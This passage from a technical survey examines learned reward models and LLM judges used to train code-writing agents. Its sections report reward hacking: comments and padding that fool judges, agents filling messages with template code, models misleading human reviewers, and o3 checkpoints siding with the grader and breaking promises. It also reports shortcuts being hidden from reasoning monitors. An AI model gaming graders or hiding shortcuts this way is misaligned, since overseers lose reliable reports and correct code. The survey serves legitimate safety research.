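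For each reward they trained the same starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with GRPO for 250 steps. The training problems came from DeepCoder, a collection of 24,000 problems with verified tests. They then sampled eight programs for every benchmark problem and counted the percentage that passed:

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | MBPP | CodeForces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.75 | 19.03 | 61.70 | 5.35 | 24.96 |
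| SkyworkRM | 18.50 | 23.22 | 67.59 | 8.00 | 29.33 |
| AceCodeRM | 22.75 | 28.34 | 71.94 | 9.74 | 33.19 |
| Tests | 23.60 | 32.00 | 76.01 | 16.43 | 37.01 |
| CodeScaler | 24.80 | 33.94 | 75.90 | 19.61 | 38.56 |

All three reward models improved the policy, and CodeScaler improved it slightly more than tests did. Its 1.55-point lead came from single runs and would not mean much alone, but Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 14-billion-parameter model and two other sets of training problems. CodeScaler had the higher average in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.1 points.

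### Learning from pairs

These reward models are built differently from the YES-or-NO critics used for repositories. A language model reads the problem and the program, and an extra output layer turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. Developers train it on pairs of programs for the same problem q, a better one c⁺ and a worse one c⁻. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, converts the difference between their scores into a probability that c⁺ is the better one:

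$$P(c^+ \succ c^-) = \sigma\bigl(r(q,c^+) - r(q,c^-)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Training minimizes −log P. If the better program scores 2.0 and the worse one 0.5, P is about 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are reversed, P is about 0.18 and the loss is 1.70, so the update corrects them much more strongly.

Adding 100 to both scores does not change the result, because the formula uses only their difference. A pairwise model therefore cannot lower its loss by learning which problems are easy, whereas a YES-or-NO critic trained on single trajectories can. This makes the pairwise model a good fit for group-relative training, which also compares only attempts at the same task. The drawback is that the scores have no natural zero or upper limit, and a score of 3 does not correspond to any particular chance of success.

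### Where the pairs came from

SkyworkRM belongs to a series of reward models described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) and trained on 26 million curated preference pairs covering many kinds of task. The best 8-billion-parameter model in the series ranked first among open reward models on seven benchmarks.

To train AceCodeRM, *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite coding questions and write about 20 tests for each, then dropped any test that a stronger model's solution failed. The researchers sampled 16 programs per question and kept about 300,000 pairs. The better program in a pair had to pass more than 80% of the tests, and the worse one had to pass at least one, with a pass rate more than 40 percentage points lower. Zeng and colleagues excluded programs that passed no tests because many had failed through a small syntax error or a missing package. AceCodeRM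 was therefore not trained on programs that failed every test, although a policy can write them during reinforcement learning.

CodeScaler is SkyworkRM fine-tuned on pairs of better and worse programs. To make the pairs, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepCoder with tests as the reward and saved the programs it wrote. They discarded those from the first 100 steps and made 52,574 pairs from the rest, each matching a program that passed every test with one that failed at least one. They also added about 30% more pairs in which the worse program was a solution to a different problem, because a policy might otherwise have found generic code that scores well on any problem.

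The critic was therefore trained on the kinds of mistakes this policy makes once reinforcement learning has begun to change it. But its training data also included test results for the same DeepCoder problems on which it later provided the reward, so some of its lead on those problems may come from having memorized what a passing solution looks like.

The runs on the other two problem sets, KodCode and rStarCoder, are a better test of CodeScaler on unfamiliar problems. The 8-billion-parameter model scored higher when trained with CodeScaler than with tests, averaging 34.78 against 32.98 after training on KodCode and 35.45 against 34.63 after training on rStarCoder. These averages include a fifth benchmark, LiveBench. However, language models had written the tests in both sets. Training on DeepCoder's verified tests gave an average of 35.00, about the same as CodeScaler's averages on the two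 synthetic sets. CodeScaler thus seems better than weak tests on new problems, but there is no evidence that it is better than good ones.

### A collapse and a steady decline

Zhu and colleagues next had GPT-4o write 20,000 more problems, without tests, and trained the same starting model on all 44,000. With CodeScaler, the policy finished 14.64 points above its starting average, and its CodeForces score reached 22.18. With SkyworkRM, responses became extremely long, the reward dropped rapidly and the run collapsed. With AceCodeRM, the run didn't collapse, but the policy's performance got worse throughout training.

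SkyworkRM's run was a training collapse rather than overoptimization in the strict sense, because the proxy score fell too. The 16,384-token cap on responses may have contributed. A response that reaches the cap may not contain a finished program, and if this happens in all eight attempts at a problem, their scores give the policy little guidance on how to recover. Overoptimization could still have come first, if longer responses scored higher until they hit the cap. Checking this would require the reward and test results from the steps before the collapse.

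The AceCodeRM run is the stronger candidate for overoptimization, since true success fell without a general breakdown. It was overoptimization if AceCodeRM's scores rose or held steady over the same steps. They probably did, because training directly optimizes those scores, but Zhu and colleagues report only the policy's performance for this run. More than half of the 44,000 problems have tests, so it would be easy to compare the scores with test results.

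In the shorter runs on 24,000 problems, both of these reward models left the policy better than it started. Their low final scores could result from slow learning, an early plateau, or a peak followed by a decline.

### Training on AceCodeRM by its own developers

Zeng and colleagues had already trained on AceCodeRM themselves, from three starting models. These are the averages over nine benchmark scores:

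| Starting model | Before training | AceCodeRM as reward | Tests as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |

The differences for the two instruction-tuned models are small and point in opposite directions. The base model improved on some benchmarks and got worse on others, which the average doesn't show. On HumanEval, a set of short and fairly easy functions, AceCodeRM raised the pass rate from 61.6% to 83.5%, nearly as high as tests did (84.1%). But four of the nine scores fell, including LiveCodeBench, from 28.7% to 25.7%, and one version of BigCodeBench, from 45.8% to 41.9%. With tests as the reward, those two scores were 28.5% and 48.6%.

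Both runs used the same training problems, so the problems alone can't explain the losses. Zeng and colleagues attribute them to "potential reward hacking". That is plausible, but they do not show AceCodeRM's scores during training or examples of programs it overrated. The run was also short, about 80 steps. A base model can gain a lot by learning to answer in the expected form, and on the easier benchmarks those gains could hide damage to its problem-solving.

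The same reward model was more useful for selecting programs than for training. Using it to pick the best of 64 programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct raised the average from 55.2 to 57.8, while training Qwen on the reward model's scores added 0.1. Zeng and colleagues concluded that future reward models for code need to be more robust.

### A syntax check and a floor for invalid code

When tests provide the reward, code that doesn't parse simply fails. A reward model may give such code a high score because it looks plausible. Zhu and colleagues added three safeguards:

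1. They take the program only from a single, well-defined code block. If a response scatters fragments over several blocks, they treat it as containing no program.
2. They parse the program into a syntax tree without running it. If parsing fails, they again treat the response as empty.
3. They give empty responses a reward of 0 and convert the raw score z of every other program so that it is always above 0:

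$$R = \begin{cases}\ln(1+e^{z}) & \text{if the program is valid}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The conversion is necessary because pairwise training does not fix where zero lies. If a valid program had a raw score of −2, invalid code given a 0 would rank above it. The formula turns −2 into 0.13, 0 into 0.69 and 4 into 4.02, which keeps valid programs in the same order. On programs from a training run, CodeScaler's average raw score was 10.94 for correct programs and 3.77 for incorrect ones. The formula barely changes scores at those levels, so its main effect is to guarantee that invalid code ranks last.

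The floor also affects groups in which every attempt is wrong. Suppose three valid but wrong programs earn 3.5, 3.8 and 4.0, and a fourth doesn't parse. Their advantages are +0.41, +0.59, +0.72 and −1.72, so the update reinforces all three wrong programs. This helps while the policy is still learning to write valid code, and the effect disappears once every program parses.

The safeguards can't help when the critic scores a valid but wrong program above a correct one. In the `average_latency` example, the well-commented wrong check, `if samples is None: return 0.0`, is valid Python.

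Unlike the repository trainers who used learned rewards, Zhu and colleagues also kept a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.005. They observed that it helped stabilize training with a reward model. The SkyworkRM run on 44,000 problems used the same setting, presumably including this penalty, but still collapsed.

### Safeguards against a better reward model

An ablation separates the effect of the safeguards from that of the extra training on code pairs. On the same four benchmarks, training on the original SkyworkRM gave an average score of 29.33. Adding the code extraction and the floor raised it to about 32.0, and then replacing SkyworkRM with CodeScaler raised it to 38.56. The safeguards therefore account for about 2.7 points of the 9.2-point gain, and the better reward model for about 6.6. Training on SkyworkRM with safeguards still scored 5 points below training on tests, so most of SkyworkRM's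 weakness lay in how it ranked valid programs.

The ablation doesn't include CodeScaler without the safeguards, so it doesn't show whether a good critic needs them. It also leaves out AceCodeRM with the safeguards. If AceCodeRM gained the same 2.7 points as SkyworkRM, it would reach about 35.9, still below the score for tests.

The quality of the tests behind the pairs also mattered. Zhu and colleagues trained another version of CodeScaler on programs from a KodCode run, whose labels came from weak synthetic tests, and used both this version and the DeepCoder version as rewards on rStarCoder. On CodeForces, the policy trained with the KodCode version scored 11.58, below the 13.19 with rStarCoder's own tests and the 15.95 with the DeepCoder version.

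Weak tests can pass programs that are too slow. One rStarCoder problem is to count the ways to arrange a flowerbed for any n from 3 to 30, but its tests stop at n = 9. A program that tries every arrangement passes them all, although it would run far too long for larger n.

### Whether finer scores explain the lead over tests

Zhu and colleagues attribute CodeScaler's advantage over tests to its finer scores, which can give partial credit to programs that are nearly right. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) tested a related idea without a critic by rewarding a 7-billion-parameter model for the share of tests that each program passed. The model learned faster at first than with an all-or-nothing reward, but its final performance was hardly any better, and it solved almost the same training problems under either reward. CodeScaler's main runs lasted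 only 250 steps, so its lead could come from faster early learning rather than better final performance.

It is also unclear how well the critic measures partial correctness. Each of its training pairs contained one program that passed all its tests and one that did not, so no pair showed which of two failing programs was closer to correct. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested existing reward models on programs that passed different shares of their tests and found that most could not distinguish degrees of partial correctness.

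When building the pairs, Zhu and colleagues tried labeling a program correct if it passed more than 70% of tests. Training with the resulting critic gave an average score of 37.94, compared with 38.56 for the strict version, and they concluded that the looser labels add noise. But the whole deficit came from MBPP, the easiest of the four benchmarks, where the score fell from 75.90 to 71.09. The looser version scored 1.1 points higher on CodeContests and 1.8 points higher on CodeForces.

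### Selection and benchmark scores as predictors of training

Zhu and colleagues also trained smaller versions of CodeScaler. They measured each reward model by the average of the policy trained on its scores, the pass rate when it selects the best of eight programs, and its accuracy on RM-Bench, a general benchmark for reward models.

| Reward model | After training | Best of 8 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
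| SkyworkRM-8B | 29.33 | 41.17 | 81.46 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 33.19 | 40.48 | 72.20 |
| CodeScaler-1.7B | 35.40 | 38.16 | 78.83 |
| CodeScaler-4B | 37.20 | 39.82 | 82.86 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 38.56 | 44.15 | 84.05 |

CodeScaler-1.7B is the worst of the five at selection, 3 points behind SkyworkRM-8B, yet training on it gave a result 6 points higher. Part of that gap comes from the safeguards, which SkyworkRM lacked in this comparison, but SkyworkRM with safeguards reached only about 32.0. Selection scores correctly predict which of two reward models trains better for 5 of the 10 possible pairs, no better than chance. RM-Bench scores do so for 8 of the 10, though they place AceCodeRM last and SkyworkRM well above it. Shum and colleagues found a similar mismatch between selection and training with their repository critics.

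Within the CodeScaler family, all three measures improve with size. The mismatch appears between reward models with different training data, which suggests that the source of the programs matters, since a reward model can be better at judging one model's mistakes than another's. In the main selection experiment, Zhu and colleagues used programs from ReasonFlux-Coder-7B, a model already trained for coding. The policy in the training runs was Qwen3-8B-Base, and CodeScaler had been trained on that model's programs.

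The discrepancy is even larger on an independent benchmark, where Paul and colleagues measured how often reward models score a working program above a faulty one. CodeScaler-8B was right for 87.42% of pairs and SkyworkRM for 87.25%, although their training results were 9 points apart. AceCodeRM was right for only 82.48%, though it trained the policy better than SkyworkRM did.

Results from chat models follow the same pattern. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on a public benchmark was negatively correlated with training results, while accuracy on the training prompts predicted them much better. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead when a benchmark's prompts differ from the training prompts.

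Malik and colleagues advise developers to adapt the training recipe of a high-ranking reward model to their own setting instead of using the finished model. Zhu and colleagues adapted a reward model successfully in CodeScaler, but they started from the finished SkyworkRM and added pairs from their own policy.

Zhu and colleagues also measured accuracy on programs from Qwen3-8B-Base's training on DeepCoder. CodeScaler ranked a random correct program above a random incorrect one 87.9% of the time, and the program it scored highest in a group was correct 79.8% of the time. These are the right kind of programs to test on, but CodeScaler's training pairs came from such a run, so the figures may be too favorable. Zhu and colleagues don't report the same figures for SkyworkRM or AceCodeRM, so it is unclear whether accuracy on the policy's own programs explains the order of the training results.

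### From a complete program to a patch

A critic can judge a contest program from the code and the problem statement, but a patch contains only the changed lines, and whether it works depends on code elsewhere in the repository. For example, a critic needs the code that calls `average_latency` to determine why returning `None` from it is harmful. Paul and colleagues found that most reward models were substantially less accurate on code from real GitHub commits than on contest code, even though each commit changed only one file.

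The safeguards would need a different form for a repository agent, because it submits a diff and there is no code block to extract. A trainer could instead give a score of 0 to patches that are empty, don't apply or leave a file unparseable. This rule might have blocked some of the short, invalid patches that the SWE-World critic accepted. It would probably matter less for an agent that runs its code before submitting, since that agent would notice most syntax errors.

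The training pairs are harder to reproduce because they came from a complete reinforcement learning run with tests as the reward. At the later runs' settings of 128 problems per step and eight programs per problem, such a run tests about 256,000 programs. This is practical for single files but would take far more compute for repositories. Repositories that cannot be built, where a critic would be most useful, could not supply any pairs, so a trainer would have to collect pairs from repositories that do run and hope that the critic's accuracy carries over to the others.

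The policy's output is also much longer in repository work. Zhu and colleagues limited responses to 16,384 tokens and gave CodeScaler only the extracted program, so an explanation outside the code block could not affect its score. SWE-RM's input also includes the agent's reasoning and its account of what it fixed, which gives the policy many more ways to affect the score without improving the code. CodeScaler stayed fixed throughout each run. A critic that remains accurate for 250 steps on short programs might become outdated sooner when the agent can change its behavior at dozens of points in every attempt.

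## What agents learn to write when a model reads their code

The short, invalid patches in SWE-World seem to be the only published example of what a repository agent learned to write to exploit a critic. Most other evidence comes from models trained to produce other things, such as web pages, phone messages and medical answers, or from experiments in which researchers altered finished programs to see whether a judge's verdict would change. A judge in these studies is a language model that grades work from written instructions, usually without special training for it.

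### Web pages that kept getting longer

Running tests can't determine whether a web page looks right, so trainers often rely on a judge. *The Verification Horizon* compared three judges as rewards for an agent that writes web pages. Two received at most the source code and fixed screenshots. When trained with these judges, the agent wrote more and more CSS, which controls a page's appearance, and JavaScript, which controls its behavior, because the extra code raised its scores. The third judge operated the page in a browser, and with it the agent's output length stayed stable and its test scores were higher. The paper presents these results as training curves, without numerical values.

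The interactive judge works in three steps:

1. A planner model reads the task and the page's structure and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicks, scrolls and form entries.
2. A program carries out the list in a real browser and records what happens on the screen.
3. A judge model compares frames from the recording, together with the source code, with a checklist for the task.

This judge still reads the code, so long code could in principle raise its scores too. But its score on a checklist item about a dropdown menu now depends mainly on whether the menu opened, while a static judge's score depends on whether the code looks as though it would open the menu. The judge still doesn't check anything outside the planned actions.

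A static judge of this kind had looked reliable beforehand. On 671 tasks, it ranked eight models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 or 0.905 depending on the scoring model, which corresponds to ordering 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models correctly. But in 15,698 head-to-head comparisons of individual pages, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Agreement was probably below half because ties counted as disagreements, but the judge was still clearly much better at ranking models than pages, and group-relative training depends on ranking attempts at the same task.

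If the interactive judge also awarded the test scores, the comparison would be biased toward the agent trained on it. A separate experiment used human evaluators instead. The researchers had a model write four versions of each page, kept the one the interactive judge preferred, and fine-tuned the model on the kept versions. Its score in human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. They did not repeat this with a static judge, so the experiment shows that the interactive judge is useful but not that it is better than a static one.

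### A phone message full of template code

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone. A verifier checks every state-changing action against a reference solution. It uses rules to check exact values, such as an email's ID, and passes the agent's free text to a judge, along with the user's request and the reference text.

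An early version of this verifier failed on search tasks when the researchers used it as a reward. In these tasks, the only agent action it checks is the final message, which should contain the answer. The agent learned to fill this message with strings that resembled increasingly complex code, and the judge accepted them. In the published example, the agent had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. Its reply began normally, then turned into a long run of nested template commands that never produced a name.

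The judge's input included the correct answer, just as the SWE-World critic's included the reference patch. A reference is evidently not enough if the judge can fail to make the right comparison. Froger and colleagues stopped the exploit by adding a second check, identical for every task, of the message's style. The repair was fairly easy because no user wants template code in a phone message. A similar rule for patches would be harder to write because some correct fixes are complicated.

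The finished verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 trajectories. The trajectories came from various models attempting the benchmark, apparently not from agents trained against the verifier, so the figure is weak evidence of how accurate the verifier would be in another long training run.

### Counting undeserved credit

Neither experiment measured how much of the agent's progress was exploitation. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models to answer questions in medicine and science, not to write code. The reward came from a judge that checked each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that question.

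For comparison, they used a panel of three stronger judges from different developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel never influenced training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked for new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge now considered satisfied but had not at the previous checkpoint. They counted a new credit as incorrect if all three panel judges rejected it. The exploitation rate at checkpoint t is the weighted share of new credits that are incorrect:

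$$E(t)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k(t)\,J_k(t)}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k(t)}$$

The sum covers every criterion k for every question, and w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the credit is new, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If a model gains 20 new credits of equal weight and the panel rejects 8 of them, the rate is 40%. A credit that even one judge accepts does not count as incorrect, so the measure probably understates the problem.

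The rate behaved very differently with a weak training judge and a strong one:

| Subject | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward climbed steeply while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Exploitation also rose in two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, when they were trained with the weak judge in medicine.

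The rate of incorrect credits can rise even if the model isn't discovering new tricks. Once the model meets most of the criteria it can meet, few genuine credits remain, so the judge's errors make up a larger share of the new ones. The proportions of the different error types barely changed during training, which supports this explanation. In 36% of 53,447 incorrect credits, the judge gave full credit when only part of a criterion was met. In 35% it treated something unstated as stated, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related but different point. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions.

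The first type could occur in code review. Suppose a rubric for `average_latency` requires that a patch "prevents the crash on an empty list and leaves other errors visible". The patch that swallows every exception meets only the first requirement, and a judge that checks only that one would reward it. Where tests exist, a trainer could compute a similar rate for patches by measuring the share of newly accepted patches that fail the tests, but nobody appears to have published this rate.

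Even with the strong judge, training improved completeness at the expense of factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges grading without one preferred the original model's. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics were partly responsible, because most criteria concerned whether something was present, which favors long answers with many claims. The web-page agent also learned to include more material for the judge to find.

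### Comments, names and unused functions

Another way to find a judge's weaknesses is to change a program's surface by hand and leave its behavior alone. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, did this with single-file contest programs in five programming languages. They took 200 problems per language, each with one correct and one wrong solution written by people, and removed all comments. Then they made one change at a time and asked six judges whether each program was correct. These are the percentages of wrong Python programs that four of the judges accepted:

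| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 36.5 | 19.3 | 16.5 |
| Comment: "correct code" | 49.0 | 48.2 | 34.7 | 41.9 |
| Comment implying an expert author | 39.2 | 39.8 | 18.7 | 16.5 |
| Comment implying a beginner | 29.0 | 32.2 | 13.2 | 15.1 |
| Comment describing a different task | 17.5 | 23.5 | 14.5 | 7.0 |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 44.6 | 48.2 | 31.0 | 18.1 |
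| One function that is never called | 32.8 | 43.2 | 19.8 | 17.2 |

The bare claim "correct code" had the largest upward effect on every judge, although long variable names affected Gemini just as strongly. Claims of expertise had little effect. Meaningless variable names made most judges more lenient. In further tests with Gemini, names as short as two letters had this effect, and it grew with length. Human readers would probably find such code harder to follow.

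Adding one unused function to a program had no consistent effect, but adding several did. Gemini accepted 36.5% of the wrong programs in their original form and 53.4% with eight unused functions added. The additions also lengthened the wrong programs from about 365 characters to nearly 2,000, so Moon and colleagues point out that they cannot separate the effect of apparent complexity from that of length.

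Asking Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict reduced the effect of the "correct code" comment on wrong programs from 11.7 to 6.7 percentage points. But Gemini also accepted fewer unaltered correct programs, 63.8% instead of 79.7%, so it had mostly become more likely to reject any program.

These judges all date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may be less easily influenced. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of model judges for software engineering, includes similar cues, such as references to a style guide and comments like "definitely handles edge cases". The comment about "graceful handling of empty input" in the `average_latency` example is similar.

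Moon and colleagues did not train a model on these verdicts, but we can roughly estimate from their figures what training would do. When GPT-4o is the judge, correcting a wrong Python program raises its chance of acceptance from 36.9% to 84.7%, a gain of about 48 points. Adding the comment gains only 12 points, but it works on any program, including ones the agent doesn't know how to fix. The agent would therefore probably learn to add the comment if it tried it.

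This particular habit would do limited damage. Once every attempt contains the comment, it gives none of them an advantage. GPT-4o would then accept 92.2% of correct programs and 49.0% of wrong ones, a gap of 43 points instead of 48. The reward would still favor correct code almost as much as before.

Padding is more troublesome because an agent can always add more. When every program contains eight unused functions, the gap between Gemini's scores for correct and wrong programs falls from 43 points to 36, and an even longer program may gain a further advantage. This could explain why the web-page agent's output kept growing instead of settling at a new length. The contest programs show that padding can raise a judge's score, but only the web pages show an agent learning to use it.

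### Reviewers who ran the code and still missed more errors

One defense is to have people inspect a sample of the accepted code. An older experiment suggests that training can make this inspection less reliable too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on APPS, a collection of hard programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. The reward came from running tests rather than from a model reading the code. A program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The researchers had noticed that human evaluators mostly wrote two or three simple tests of their own, and designed the reward to imitate this.

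Ten computer science and engineering students then judged programs from before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own inputs. The share of programs they approved was 14.3 percentage points higher after the model was trained, although correctness had barely changed. Their overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the share of wrong programs the students approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

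The evaluators spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not being careless. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the evaluator's first test, but afterwards some wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote while failing many in the full set. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so the evaluators found the logic harder to follow and relied more on their tests.

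Training on two simple tests removes wrong programs that fail simple tests, leaving those that a reviewer with simple tests will miss. The model didn't need any notion of deceiving people to produce this result. When Wen and colleagues used the full set of tests as the reward, correctness improved and the wrong programs misled evaluators far less often.

The experiment was small, and its programming result was only just significant (p = 0.049). Nobody has repeated it with repository patches and a learned critic. If the same thing happens there, audits of accepted patches would become less accurate during training, unless the auditors use tests unlike the reward. How the code's style changes also depends on the grader. Wen and colleagues' model wrote less modular code because its reward did not depend on readability, whereas a critic that reads code might give higher scores to tidy, heavily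 commented programs.

### How much a trajectory critic relies on narration

A repository critic often reads the agent's code along with its plans, its comments on test output and its closing summary. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested how much this text matters. They trained 14-billion-parameter YES-or-NO critics on different parts of the trajectory, then had each critic choose among 26 attempts at every task in SWE-bench Verified. One critic apparently received everything except the agent's written thoughts.

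| What the critic reads | Accuracy | Resolve rate after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Everything except the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that critics rely heavily on features such as the agent's thoughts, although the patch alone determines whether the fix works. The first and last rows show that the trajectory matters, since removing it lowers performance by 5.2 percentage points. But removing only the thoughts lowers it by 1.4 points, or about seven tasks. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the rest of the trajectory, such as the commands the agent ran and their output. These are legitimate evidence, because an agent that reproduced the bug and then saw its own test pass is more likely to have fixed it.

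The researchers also measured the critic's attention, the weights that a language model places on different parts of its input. They looked at an attempt that the critic had wrongly judged to have fixed an issue in SymPy, a mathematics library. The two passages with the highest average attention were both from the agent's claims of success. One was a list of achievements that included "Ensured edge cases are handled", and the other began "Great! The fix works."

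This is a good illustration of how a critic might go wrong, but the main evidence is one example, and attention may not show what determined the answer. It doesn't establish that critics generally rely more on narration than on the patch. Testing that would require changing the narration while keeping the patch and the commands the same, much as Moon and colleagues changed comments.

Even if a critic uses an agent's narration accurately at first, that narration can mislead it once training begins. Before training on the critic's scores, agents that announce success may have succeeded more often than those that don't, so the critic correctly learns to treat the announcement as evidence of success. Training then rewards the announcement itself, which the agent can make after any patch. The more often it announces success after a wrong patch, the less reliable that evidence becomes. Jain and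 colleagues used their critics only for selection, so they did not observe this.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as a reason to hide the trajectory from the judge. One agent first explores the repository and writes a checklist for the issue. A judge then scores the final patch against the checklist without seeing the steps that produced the patch. When a judge chose among 16 attempts per task by a Qwen agent, the chosen patches resolved 40.6% of tasks with the checklist and 37.1% without it. With a stronger coding agent, the figures were 54.2% and 50.2%.

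Repository context can therefore improve a judge without giving it the agent's own account. Several checklist items also test whether the edits are small and confined to the right place, which would penalize the kind of padding that the web-page agent learned. But Raghavendra and colleagues did not compare their method with a critic that reads whole trajectories, and their results also concern selection rather than training. If used as a training reward, the checklist could still suffer from the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found in medical rubrics, such as full credit for meeting half a criterion.

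### When the score depends on the agent's reasoning

A critic that reads the agent's reasoning creates another problem, because training then changes what the agent writes there. Suppose two attempts at the `average_latency` issue submit the same incorrect but well-commented check. In one, the agent writes "I have not run this with an empty list", and in the other it falsely writes "All edge cases verified". A critic that reads only the patch gives both the same score. A critic that reads the trajectory might give 0.5 to the first and 0.9 to the second. The update would then make the agent less likely to write the honest sentence and more likely to write the false one.

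Those scores would be reasonable, since an admitted lack of testing is a sign of problems in the code. But the agent can raise its score either by testing the empty-list case or by leaving out the admission, and leaving it out takes less work.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored the run by reading the reasoning would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

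That penalty targeted shortcuts, whereas a patch critic estimates whether the code works, so the accident is not direct evidence about critics. The same mechanism seems likely to apply to them, though. If sentences that reveal a shortcut or a doubt lower the critic's score, training makes them rarer, even if nobody meant to penalize them. The trainer would then lose useful evidence of exploitation just as the critic's scores were becoming less trustworthy.

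Leaving the agent's reasoning out of the critic's input removes the direct pressure on that reasoning. In Jain and colleagues' selection experiment, this hurt selection only slightly as long as the critic still received the rest of the trajectory. An agent could still influence the critic through claims in code comments, commit messages or the text that its scripts print. The commands an agent runs are harder to fake, and the behavior monitor in *The Verification Horizon* relies on them, along with file edits and network access.

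### Models that side with their grader

The behavior described so far doesn't require the agent to know what a critic is, since trial and error would be enough to reinforce whatever scores well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models also act on their beliefs about the grader, meaning whatever process scores their output. This is difficult to test because a model that seeks a high score from its grader behaves identically to one that seeks to help its user, as long as the grader rewards what the user wants.

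The researchers therefore gave models beliefs in which the two conflict. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which, for example, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. A second copy received documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then wrote code for ordinary tasks, with no mention of the preferences in the prompt. If R₁ is the rate of double quotation marks when the grader supposedly prefers them, and R₂ is the rate when users do, the measure is the gap in log-odds:

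$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied this to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3, taken from a version with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three choices of style, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoint, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. Gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to the documents. The growth was clear on short Python tasks, but smaller and less certain on an agentic programming benchmark, which is closer to repository work.

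In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards completing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task completed.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
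|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint could behave very honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it predicted the grader would favor. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that others had trained to cheat on programming tests. When choosing between two ways of building a list in Python, this version shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

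On tests designed to bring out this tendency, two of the o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least some cases, the model acted on a belief about the grader without writing it down.

Such beliefs could remove a form of protection against weaknesses in the critic. Training can reinforce only what the agent tries, so a weakness does no harm if the agent never happens upon it. But an agent that expects the critic to score confident comments highly might include them from the first step of training. It might also guess at weaknesses that no earlier agent had found by chance.

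No experiment has yet offered an agent a choice between a correct patch and a wrong one that it believes its critic would prefer. The style choices that Højmark and colleagues tested had no right answer, so a model could please the grader without writing worse code. Their promise test put honesty in conflict with finishing the task, not with correctness.

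## Combining the critic with tests

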